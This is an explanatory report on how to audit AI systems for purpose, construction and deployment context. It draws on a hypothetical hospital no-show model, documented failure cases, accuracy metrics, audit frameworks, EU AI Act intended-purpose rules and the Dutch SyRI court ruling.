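# Auditing AI projects: purpose, construction and deployment context

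## What an AI audit checks

An AI audit is a systematic evaluation of an AI system against stated claims, expectations or standards. The auditor writes down what the system should do, gathers evidence of what it does, and reports where the two differ. Companies, regulators, journalists and academic researchers audit hospital risk scores, hiring tools, search engines and chatbots. An AI project can go wrong in its purpose, its construction or the setting where people use it, and an audit has to check each separately.

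In a hypothetical project, a city hospital builds a model that predicts which patients will miss an outpatient appointment. The model uses booking records to score every appointment, and the booking desk phones the patients with high scores.

The project fails the purpose check if the hospital stops phoning patients who are predicted to miss appointments and double-books their slots instead. If people with insecure work and no car miss the most appointments, they will be the ones left waiting whenever two patients turn up for one slot. The project would then be a bad one even if its predictions were excellent. It could also fail the purpose check because the task is impossible. If most patients miss appointments because of something that happened that morning, the hospital couldn't predict those absences from booking records.

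A project with a sound purpose can still fail in construction. For example, developers might train a model to predict missed appointments using a field called "reason for rebooking", which clerks fill in only after a patient has failed to appear. The model does very well in testing because the field reveals the answer, but in real use the field is empty when the model makes its prediction. A model with a sound purpose and clean data can still fail because of its deployment context, for example when a children's clinic in the countryside adopts it. Parents bring the patients there and hardly anybody misses a visit, so patterns from working adults in a city are a poor guide.

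An auditor can find the rebooking field by reading the code and the data, but has to interview managers to learn about the double-booking. Neither method helps with the country clinic, for which the auditor needs the clinic's own records. Passing one check is therefore no evidence about the other two.

A real case from before machine learning shows the same gap. American Airlines developed SABRE, a reservation system for travel agents, in 1960. As the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa recounts in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), rival airlines noticed their flights missing from the search results and compiled data on the pattern. When the US Civil Aeronautics Board investigated in 1983, American's president replied, in effect, that the airline had built the system to favour its own flights. The Board banned the bias even though SABRE worked as its owner intended.

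### Criterion, evidence and finding

*Auditing AI* (MIT Press, 2026), by eleven scholars, lawyers and policy specialists writing as the Marquand House Collective, defines an audit broadly. Its definition, quoted by Diakopoulos in *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026), covers the "core claims, expectations, or standards pertaining to an AI system". *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) has a stricter definition that includes independence. Metaxa co-wrote *Auditing AI* but, in the Penn interview, describes audits as a way to understand a system without direct access to its internals.

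The hospital's review of its own model is not an audit if audits must be independent, and a review of source code is not one if audits must be done from outside. The book's wider definition includes both. An audit of construction needs this wider definition because the faulty rebooking field would be very hard to find from outside. Who should do the work and how much they may see are choices to make for each audit.

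In every audit, the auditor reaches findings by judging evidence against criteria, which are written requirements. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) covers audits of how organisations run themselves, but the same logic applies to AI audits. Under these guidelines, criteria can come from standards, laws and an organisation's own policies. The auditor first collects and verifies information, then generates findings, and then determines conclusions.

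For the country clinic, a criterion might be that the model flags at least half of all missed appointments and that at least one in three of its flags is right. The evidence is a list of 1,000 appointments, with the score the model gave each one beforehand and a record of who came. Suppose patients missed 20 of these appointments, and the model flagged 110, including 12 of the 20 missed. The finding is that the model meets the first requirement, because it flagged 12 of 20 missed appointments, and fails the second, because only 12 of its 110 flags were right.

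An audit only works if someone can test the criterion. In 1961 the engineer W. A. Hosier gave an example of a useless requirement: a program that "shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it". Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, repeated this warning and other lessons from Hosier's paper. Boehm compared the lessons with 50 student accounts of recent software projects around Los Angeles and concluded that engineers were still ignoring them about half the time.

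### Verification, validation and accreditation

Software engineers have long distinguished verification, which checks whether the developers built the system that their specification describes, from validation, which checks whether the system does what its intended use requires. Barry Boehm phrased the distinction as two questions in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives them as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

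Boehm's 1979 paper describes software that would pass verification but still fail its users. One team wrote a well-structured order-processing program without first working out what the whole system had to do, and it was slower and more error-prone than the clumsy manual process it replaced. Another well-structured system could not keep up with its users' real workload. Boehm argued that an engineer's job includes helping to arrive at an appropriate specification, as well as correctly programming the one given.

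Builders of simulation models took validation further, partly because governments were making decisions based on the models' output. *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent and Balci, 2017) describes how the US Congress became concerned in 1974 about whether the government's computer models were correct, and asked its audit office to investigate. Models behind a plan for national energy independence had helped prompt the request. By 1979, a committee of simulation specialists had defined validity in terms of a model's "domain of applicability" and intended application.

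Sargent (2015) explains in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* that a model can be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another, so its validity must be judged separately for each use. One failure within the intended domain is enough to make the model invalid, but even many successes don't show that it is valid under untested conditions. Sargent adds that developers should decide how accurate the model needs to be before they start building it, or very soon after.

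The US Department of Defense, which first issued its policy on the subject in 1996, adds a formal decision called accreditation. DoD (2024) defines it as the official certification that a model or simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. The paperwork has to identify the version of the model and its intended use, meaning the class of problems, how the user will apply the model and the type of output. Under such a rule, the hospital could accredit its model for phoning adult outpatients in the city. It would need a new decision to use the model for double-booking or at the country clinic.

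The person who decides can err in either direction. Sargent and Balci's earlier statistical work called the rejection of a valid model the builder's risk and the acceptance of an invalid one the user's risk. (In the hospital's case the patients would bear a good part of the user's risk.)

Verification covers much of the construction check, and validation for a specific use covers much of the check on deployment context. They fit purpose least well, because validation in this tradition tests a model against its intended use but doesn't test whether that use is a good one. A reliable double-booking model would pass. Sargent also separates simulation models, which contain explicit causal relationships, from empirical models such as regressions, which developers derive purely from data. Most machine-learning models are empirical in this sense, so an auditor usually has no written theory of patient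 behaviour to show an expert and has to rely more on the data and on tests in the place of use.

### How deployed systems have failed

The three checks are useful only if they catch the failures that actually happen. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known classification of those failures. It covers 283 cases from 2012 to 2021, selected from a public repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies compiled by journalism professionals. The researchers included a case if the technology was presented as AI, machine learning or data-driven, and if the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. They tagged each case with a cause, then merged and regrouped the tags over several rounds into ten types of failure in four groups. These groups roughly correspond to the three checks.

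| Group | Types of failure | Example | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible; practically impossible | Inferring "criminality" from a face | Purpose |
| Engineering failures | Design; implementation; missing safety features | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, which rested on corrupt data | Construction |
| Post-deployment failures | Poor robustness; adversarial attack; unanticipated interactions | Las Vegas police running face searches on unsuitable photographs | Deployment context |
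| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities | ScaleFactor's "AI" bookkeeping, most of which human accountants did by hand | Any of the three |

The taxonomy shows that each type of failure occurs but cannot show how common each one is. The cases are those that reached the press, and the researchers chose examples from news reports and academic papers to illustrate each type clearly.

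Raji and colleagues' table matches the three checks only loosely in several places. They study systems that do not work, so the table has no row for a system that works well for a bad end, such as SABRE. It also has no place for the question that auditors raised about LYFT, a proposed score for ranking kidney patients by the years of life a transplant would bring. According to HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), a review of the MIT Press book, the audit measured differences by age, gender, geography and race, and forced a debate about who deserves the chance to live longer. Greater accuracy would not settle that debate, so the purpose check has to cover whether a system should do its task as well as whether it can.

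Some failures also start at one stage of a project and are discovered at another. Hundreds of US hospitals installed a model from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Raji and colleagues class it as an implementation failure because testing before launch seems to have been insufficient, but the evidence came from outside researchers who tried the model in a hospital setting after it was already in use. An auditor who saw only the developer's own test results might well have passed it. Idaho's formula similarly had problems in both construction and deployment. The team that built it had to discard two-thirds of its records because of errors, and the people who reviewed appeals felt they had no authority to question the result.

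Communication failures are the hardest to classify, because an overstated claim can hide a failure of any kind. Raji and colleagues note that such claims often accompany other faults. In their example, the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face-recognition product, Rekognition, to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots. At the default setting, the product wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that police should require a confidence of 95% or 99%, but its marketing had used 80% or 85%, and at least one police client did not know it needed to change the default. A buyer could not tell from the sales material whether the fault lay in the product, its settings or the way police used it. An auditor does better to treat the vendor's claim as another criterion to test.

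Audits can fail to check whether a tool works. Raji and colleagues observe that audits of hiring tools concentrate on the four-fifths rule and rarely mention whether anyone has validated the tool's predictions. Under this rule, each protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's rate, so a tool that picked applicants at random would tend to pass.

### Reading the test results

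Much of the evidence in an audit consists of counts of right and wrong predictions. Suppose the city hospital tests its model on 1,000 appointments, 100 of which patients missed.

| | Patient missed it | Patient came | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged it | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Model did not flag it | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 90 appointments that the model flagged although the patient came are false positives. The 40 missed appointments that it did not flag are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 60 of 150, or 40%.

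Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is 87% in this table, which is lower than the 90% that a model would score if it never flagged anybody.

Precision depends on how common the event is, so it can fall sharply when a model is used somewhere new. At the country clinic, patients miss only 20 appointments in 1,000. If sensitivity stays at 60% and specificity at 90%, the model catches 12 of those 20 and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980, which gives the 110 flags in the earlier finding. Only 12 of the 110 are correct, so precision has fallen from 40% to 11% even though sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

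Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, the score above which the model raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more missed appointments but usually produces more false alarms, and the right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does. A needless reminder call takes a minute. Mistakes mattered far more in 2015, when the Educational Testing Service, an American organisation that ran English tests in the UK, used voice recognition to look for people who had sat those tests for someone else. Raji and colleagues report that the service classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and that the Home Office began cancelling visas on that basis. Experts' estimates of the error rate ran from 1% to 30%. If that rate means the share of "invalid" verdicts that were wrong, the number of tests wrongly classified as invalid was between about 340 and more than 10,000. Nobody outside the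 service knew how it had weighed missed cheats against false accusations, but the design did little to protect the falsely accused.

Two other measures use the model's scores directly and need no threshold. The AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The hospital's test set contains 90,000 possible pairs of one missed and one kept appointment. An AUC of 0.8 would mean that the missed appointment has the higher score in 72,000 of those pairs, counting each tie as half a pair.

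The AUC measures only ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, patients miss about 20 of every 100 appointments to which it gives a 20% chance of a miss. If a programming error halved every score, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the hospital would expect 10 empty slots where 20 occurred. Outside researchers found that Epic's sepsis model was poorly calibrated. A hospital that reads a poorly calibrated score as a probability will misjudge its patients' risk, even if the model ranks them well.

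## Choosing the criteria, the auditor and the access

Test results mean little unless the auditor has established which system is being tested, what it is for and what would count as a failure. Someone also has to choose the auditor and decide what they may see. These choices, made before any testing, largely determine which failures the audit can find.

### The system and its stated purpose

The auditor starts by deciding which parts of the system to audit. At the city hospital, a narrow audit would cover only the model that scores appointments. A wider one would add the threshold for flagging an appointment, the screen the clerks see and what they do about a flagged appointment. Double-booking happens outside the model, so the narrow audit would miss the project's worst fault.

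*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical hiring tool that splits its list of candidates into pages, so recruiters mostly contact the people on the first page. An auditor who looks only at the scores could find them fair and miss the effect of the page break.

Official definitions can also narrow the boundary of an audit. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for US banks, excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A definition like that would probably have left out SABRE's ranking of flights. The auditor should therefore write down the boundary, the version of the system, and anything left out and why.

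The auditor next needs to find out what the developer says the system is for. The stated purpose may be in the contract, the manual, the project proposal or the sales brochure, and these often conflict. When they do, it is safest to record the conflict and test the broadest claim, since a buyer may have relied on it. Amazon's marketing of Rekognition, with its lower confidence settings, is an example of the material an auditor would want.

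Sometimes nobody wrote down the project's purpose. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) suggest that auditors inside a company can work with the engineers to construct missing documents. This is sensible for a dataset description but riskier for a statement of purpose, because one written afterwards will tend to fit whatever the system turned out to do. An auditor should label such a statement as a reconstruction and compare it with an older document, such as the original budget request.

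### Intended purpose in law

In the European Union, a system's stated purpose has legal consequences. The EU AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, places most duties on the "provider", the organisation that builds a system, or has it built, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as set out in the provider's instructions for use, technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials and statements. The idea comes from EU product safety law, as CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* explains.

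Intended purpose also helps determine whether a system is "high-risk" and so subject to the Act's heavier duties. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the classification on 19 May 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox interprets them to mean that a system falls under Annex III only if its intended purpose matches a listed use, and that having a human reviewer does not affect this.

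This gives a provider a reason to describe the purpose narrowly, and an auditor a reason to compare the description with how customers use the system. The Act's concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" also helps, because it covers uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a hospital with a list of likely absentees and a shortage of slots might predictably start double-booking, regardless of the instructions in the manual.

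A deployer that changes an AI system's purpose can take on the provider's duties. Suppose a hospital in the EU buys software to sort incoming letters, which is not a high-risk use, and then uses it to rank job applicants, which is. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system. The original provider must still cooperate. Since the 2026 amendment, this explicitly includes handing over relevant technical documentation, warning of known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing.

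However, the original provider does not have to give this help if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital would then have a developer's duties but no right under this rule to the original provider's documents, so it should check for such a clause before changing the system's use.

The rule on changed purposes applies to systems that were not previously high-risk. If a system was already high-risk, the test is whether the deployer has made a "substantial modification", which includes an unplanned change to the system that alters the purpose for which it was assessed. It is less clear whether this wording covers a deployer that uses unchanged software for a different high-risk task.

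An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed these duties. It is dated 8 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and entered into force on 27 July. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review reports. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, apply from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by then. An auditor can already use the Act's high-risk requirements as criteria, but a system that fails them in December 2026 is not yet breaking those rules.

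US medical-device law uses a similar concept, "intended use", to help determine how strictly the maker must control the design. Raji and colleagues contrast a tongue depressor, in the lowest risk class, with a deep brain implant, in the highest. They point out that the same algorithm could have very different risks depending on whether it was meant to identify cats or tumours. Device makers must keep evidence that the finished product matches its intended use.

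The US federal rule on device labelling, 21 CFR 801.4, defines intended use as the objective intent of those legally responsible for the label. Regulators can infer that intent from the product's design and the circumstances of its sale, as well as from what the company says. However, a company's knowledge that doctors use a device in some other way is not enough on its own to establish that the company intends that use. The EU definition relies more on the provider's own materials. Under either definition, the auditor still needs to find out how people use the product.

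### Criteria from existing frameworks

Once the purpose is written down, the auditor can choose criteria. Lam and colleagues require criteria to be conditions that an auditor can verify or observe, specific enough to support an unambiguous opinion on whether the system meets them. Most auditors borrow criteria from published frameworks rather than write a full set themselves, and these frameworks differ considerably in what they cover.

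The most detailed framework for audits by a company's own staff is SMACTR, which Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed in 2020. The auditors work before launch and take their criteria from the company's declared ethical principles. The five stages that give the framework its name are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Two invented projects illustrate the stages, a photo booth that takes a picture when somebody smiles and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

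During scoping, the auditors read the product requirements and ask whom the system will affect and how badly it could hurt them. They produce an ethical review and a social impact assessment, but barely examine the system. In the mapping stage, they find out who built each part, interview those people and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences. For the screening tool, a false positive could break up a family and a false negative could lead to a child's death. The photo booth's failures are milder but affect particular groups, such as autistic customers or those from cultures where people don't smile in photographs.

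In artifact collection, the auditors gather the documents and check them off against a list. The documents include a datasheet, which describes how a dataset was created, and a model card, which gives a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. The datasheet for the photo booth shows that about 78% of the faces belonged to people aged 45 or under. In testing, the auditors try inputs that they expect to cause the failures they have listed, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.

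In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles, agree on repairs with the engineers and file the whole history. The photo booth gets more varied training data and an opt-in screen. The screening tool may be stalled or cancelled.

SMACTR covers purpose better than most frameworks because the auditors question the intended use before there is a finished product to defend. Its criteria are its weakness, because an auditor cannot tell from principles such as "justice" how large a gap between groups is acceptable, and Raji and colleagues leave that threshold open. Both projects are imaginary, so they show how the procedure works but not whether it prevents harm.

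The national audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a white paper for public auditors, in 2020 and have since revised it. Its audit catalogue covers project management, data, model development and the model in production, and pairs the risks at each stage with questions and tests. It suits auditors with legal powers to demand documents, such as the Netherlands Court of Audit, which has since examined a series of government algorithms. Public auditors may be less free to question a project's purpose. The UK's national auditor, for example, can examine whether a department meets its policy objectives but cannot question the merits of those objectives.

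The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Map deals with purpose and context. An organisation using Map documents the system's intended purposes, the relevant laws, the users and the planned setting. It then compares expected benefits and costs, examines the risks of components bought from others and describes the likely effects on people. The answers should help it decide early whether to go ahead with the project. Map is a good source of questions but does not define what counts as a pass. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that auditors are converging on the NIST framework and the EU AI Act, and describe both as still quite broad.

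Lam and colleagues borrowed from financial auditing to design an audit that gives a definite verdict. In their "criterion audit", an independent outsider judges a system against public criteria derived from a law or standard. The auditor first learns how the system works. The audited company then submits evidence for each criterion, and the auditor checks whether it is true, for instance by watching staff rerun a calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes a report, and the system receives a certificate showing whether it passed or failed.

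Lam and colleagues applied the method to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools. The law requires only a statistical comparison of outcomes between groups. They added criteria on governance and risk assessment because, they argue, nobody can trust the statistics without knowing how the company produced them. Under these criteria, the company must justify what it counts as a good outcome, such as an interview or a job offer. It must also name someone who is accountable for bias and has real influence over the product.

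None of the audit's 14 criteria requires evidence that the tool's scores predict who will do the job well, so it has the same gap as audits built on the four-fifths rule. This gap comes mostly from the law, because a criterion audit has the same limits as the text its criteria come from.

### A framework tried on two real projects

Kim and colleagues went further than most by testing their framework on real systems. They call the process "assurance" and reserve "audit" for something narrower and more punitive, but it is an audit in this report's sense. The assessor identifies the people in six roles, from leaders and developers to end-users and affected communities, and interviews them about every stage of the project. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, then uses a grid to rate each topic as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, once for the process the team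 followed and once for the outcome. The whole system receives one of four grades, the lowest of which is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation".

The first trial covered a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. In interviews, four employees described pressure from the business to be seen doing something with AI, and little evidence that the task was technically feasible. The intended users had little say, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The second trial covered a system, still in testing, that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. One of the seven people interviewed, an end-user, wanted to know how the model affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out.

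These are ordinary failures of purpose, and a few hours of interviews revealed them. The trials provide much less evidence about the rest of the framework. The researchers did not collect either system's data, performance records or documentation, so the ratings of outcomes had little basis. They also interviewed nobody who was seeking housing.

Six experts also commented after a ten-minute presentation. They mostly found the framework clear and complete, though one thought it too high-level and another thought it less suited to general-purpose AI. For such AI, other researchers propose separate audits of the developer, the model and each application. One expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to the framework. The research received funding from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance. This is no reason to dismiss the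 interviews, but it would take a longer study to show whether the framework improves AI systems.

### Certificates and bank guidance

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and controls through which an organisation governs its AI. An organisation can be certified as meeting it. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers' competence and impartiality. The certificate covers the management system rather than any particular model, which a buyer can easily miss. The hospital could hold one and still run a model with a leaking rebooking field. An auditor can treat the certificate as a sign that records should exist, and ask to see them.

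US banks have worked under model-risk guidance since 2011, when regulators issued a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026, although many frameworks, including Kim and colleagues', still cite the old letter. Under the new guidance, a good development process generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. Validation then examines the model's design, assumptions and data, compares its outputs with what happened, and continues through monitoring. A bank that extends a model to a new use should consider further analysis of that use and its limitations.

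This is one of the few frameworks that treat purpose, construction and context as connected parts of the same job, but its scope is narrow. The agencies wrote it mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The OCC, one of the three agencies, says in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators plan to request information about banks' use of both.

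| Framework | Purpose | Construction | Deployment context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMACTR, by Raji and colleagues | Whom the use affects; fit with the company's principles | Datasheets, model cards, tests aimed at listed failures | Likely users and misuse, considered before launch |
| Public auditors' catalogue | Clear project aims and responsibilities | Data quality and model development | Performance and upkeep in production |
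| NIST's Map function | Intended purposes, benefits and costs; whether to proceed | Known limits and bought-in components (testing comes under Measure) | Laws, users and planned setting |
| Criterion audit for New York, by Lam and colleagues | Nothing on whether the tool should exist or can work | Group outcomes, and the data and definitions behind them | Risks of bias in use; who is accountable |
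| Third-party assurance, by Kim and colleagues | Net benefit over current practice | Process and outcome at each stage | Fit with existing work, rollout and monitoring |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the organisation sets objectives and assesses impacts | Whether it controls data and development | Whether it controls use and monitors systems |
| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | Statement of purpose, matched to business use | Design, assumptions, data and developmental tests | Real outcomes, changing conditions and new uses |

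A workable set of criteria for the hospital would combine Map's questions for the purpose, the public auditors' catalogue for the data and code, and the hospital's own numerical limits for the country clinic. The hospital should set these limits before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to choose ones that the model already meets.

### Internal and external auditors

Internal auditors can start before launch, when a project is still easy to stop, and can see intermediate models and training data that companies usually withhold from outsiders. But they work for the organisation they are judging. Raji and colleagues concede that independence is hard in that position and warn against audits that become reputation management. *Can AI be Auditable?* points out that companies rarely share the results, which leaves the public with little information.

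An external auditor is more credible than an internal one but often arrives late and sees less. External auditors aren't always independent either, because the audited company frequently pays them. Lam and colleagues consider it acceptable for the company to pay for the audit itself, given rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Possible safeguards include a ban on selling the client other services, legal liability for false assurance, and having the government choose the auditor. New York's rules bar people from auditing a tool if they helped to develop, distribute or use it, or if they have a financial interest in a company that did.

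There is a real disagreement about whether outside auditors should run their own tests. In what Lam and colleagues call direct assessment, they do. In indirect verification, the company runs the tests and the auditor checks the quality of the work. Lam and colleagues prefer the second approach, partly because it is cheaper at scale and partly because auditors may lack the distance to judge tests that they ran themselves. They also admit that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. (Their own firm, BABL AI, sells audits of this kind.)

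It is fair to worry that auditors who run their own tests will be checking their own work, but a second auditor could review it. Making up for a test that the company never ran is much harder. If the hospital tests its model only on city patients, even perfect verification of those tests won't show the auditor how the model performs at the country clinic. Indirect verification is reasonable where the criteria specify the tests in detail. Otherwise, the auditor should keep the right to run at least a few tests of their own.

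The bank guidance describes "effective challenge", a useful test for any auditor, internal or external. Reviewers need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence to get changes made. Internal staff tend to lack independence, which matters most when they audit a project's purpose. In Kim and colleagues' first trial, the organisation's leaders pushed for the tagging tool, so an employee who questioned its purpose would have had to tell them their idea was poor. Outsiders tend to lack influence unless a law, a regulator or a contract gives weight to their findings. For a system that can seriously harm people, it is better to combine internal review from the start with an external auditor who can reopen any part of that review.

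### What each level of access can show

Black-box access lets the auditor submit inputs and see outputs. It suits tests of behaviour, such as comparing error rates between groups or changing one detail of a case to see whether the score changes. An auditor who brings records from the country clinic can also use it to check part of the deployment context. The auditor can assess little of the project's purpose this way. Scores no better than chance would suggest that the task is impossible, but the outputs would not reveal a plan to double-book.

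A black-box test can also miss construction faults. An auditor who varied the rebooking field might notice that it greatly changes the score, but would probably take it for a strong predictor, because the outputs don't show when clerks fill it in.

With full model access, the auditor can read the code, inspect the model's internal parameters and run it freely. This is the best access for the construction check, especially if it includes the training data, which companies often treat as a separate secret. The auditor can see which fields the model uses, repeat the developer's tests and look for errors such as the one that halved every score. But the auditor can't learn from the model how clerks respond to a flag, or who attends a clinic that the developers never visited.

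The purpose check requires access to documents and staff. This access also fills gaps in the other two checks, since a clerk can quickly explain when the rebooking field gets its value. But documents and people's memories are both unreliable. According to *Can AI be Auditable?*, developers often regard documentation as optional and time-consuming. Staff also leave. Three successive teams had worked on the housing system in Kim and colleagues' trial, and one interviewee struggled to recall the early stages. Auditors therefore need to check what people say about a system against logs, data or a test.

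A customer auditing a system bought from a vendor may get neither the code nor the training data. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve recognises this but still expects a bank to understand the vendor's design and data and to monitor results. The customer should therefore write access into the purchase contract. If the developer refuses access that a criterion needs, the auditor should report that the criterion could not be tested, and never count it as a pass.

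For the hospital's model, a first request for evidence might include:

- the project proposal, the contract, the user manual and any sales material, with dates;
- minutes or emails showing who approved the project and which alternatives they considered;
- a description of every data field, including when staff fill it in;
- the code, the training and test data, and the developer's full test results, including failed versions;
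- the current version number, the threshold and a log of changes to either;
- written instructions to the booking desk, and interviews with clerks, managers and patients;
- scores recorded before each appointment at the country clinic, matched with who came;
- complaints, incident reports and records of occasions when clerks overrode the model.

The auditor also has to specify how many records are needed. The earlier finding that the model flags at least half of the country clinic's missed appointments was based on only 20 missed appointments, of which the model flagged 12, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance variation in the sample, runs from about 39% to 78%, so the true rate could well be below half. To estimate a rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, the auditor needs roughly 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1², or 93 missed appointments. Country patients miss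 only 2% of their appointments, so the request should cover about 4,650 appointments. At the city hospital, where patients miss 10%, about 930 would be enough.

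## Checking whether the purpose is appropriate and achievable

The purpose check comes first because a project is cheapest to stop before anyone has built it. The auditor works through six steps, using the documents and interviews requested at the start:

1. Write down the decision that the system will change and the action that follows.
2. Test whether that use is legal.
3. Ask whether anyone can predict the outcome, or do the task, with the data available.
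4. Name the benefit and work out who bears the errors.
5. Compare the system with a simple rule, with present practice and with doing nothing.
6. Decide whether to proceed, change the project or stop.

Checking in this order saves effort, because auditors don't need to test the accuracy of an unlawful project or calculate the benefits of an impossible one. If the system is already in use, the last step is to decide whether to keep it.

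### The decision and the action

If a benefits agency proposes a model to "reduce fraud", the auditor cannot test that purpose, because it leaves out what would happen to the people the model flags. A better version would be: "The model scores every new claim. An officer investigates each claim above the threshold within ten days, and the agency keeps paying the claimant meanwhile." If the agency instead stopped payments as soon as the model flagged a claim, the model's error rate would be the same, but an honest claimant could lose the money they need for rent.

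Even a correct prediction may not show which action will help. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of students at high risk of dropping out. Extra support might keep a student who is struggling with the work, but would do little for one who is about to move to another city. A model may give both students the same score. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. For example, a court that sets higher bail because a model predicts reoffending may make reoffending more likely.

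Other researchers think prediction alone is often enough. *Compounding Injustice* (2020) summarises an argument by Kleinberg and colleagues, who compare many policy decisions to deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one has no effect on the rain, so a good forecast is enough to make the decision. Wang and colleagues reply that they came across no real policy problem of this kind.

Comparing the agency's action to carrying an umbrella, which does not change whether it rains, is still a useful test. If the action changes the outcome, or helps some people more than others with the same score, the agency needs evidence about the action's effects as well as the prediction. Fraud detection is closer to the umbrella case than bail or school support is, because investigating a claim does not change whether the claimant lied on it.

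### Whether the use is legal

The legal questions differ by country and sector, but a Dutch case shows what a court may ask. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) linked records from different public bodies and flagged people for investigation over possible benefit, tax or labour-law fraud. Several civil society groups, two individuals and a trade union federation challenged it. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court ruled that the law behind the system violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life.

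Article 8 allows a government to interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, a legitimate aim and a pressing social need. The interference must also be proportionate, so that the aim justifies the loss of privacy, and there should be no less intrusive way to achieve the aim.

Both sides agreed that SyRI's aim of fighting fraud was legitimate. The court also found a pressing need, citing undisputed figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between half a billion and a billion euros in welfare fraud. The law failed because its safeguards were too weak for a purpose broad enough to allow the use of almost any information about almost anyone. It allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing records, and the judges found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that was not eligible. Each agency decided for itself whether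 its own data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combination of data beforehand.

The government's secrecy made this worse. The system gave points for risk indicators and flagged people above a cut-off, but the government would not disclose the indicators, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour. The court therefore could not check the government's assurance that SyRI was a simple decision tree, or find out whether it discriminated. This was a real concern because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. A risk report could stay on file for two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell the person concerned.

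Based on the ruling, the auditor should ask the agency to show which law permits the use, explain why it needs each category of data, describe the less intrusive methods it considered and provide a review by somebody with no stake in the project.

The claimants argued that SyRI's projects had produced no results, but the court held that a government can show a pressing need without first proving that a system works. *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (DutchNews.nl, 2020) cites a newspaper report that it was unclear whether SyRI had detected any fraud in four areas where it had run. A system can be lawful and still not work, so the auditor has to check separately whether it can do its job.

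### Whether the task is possible

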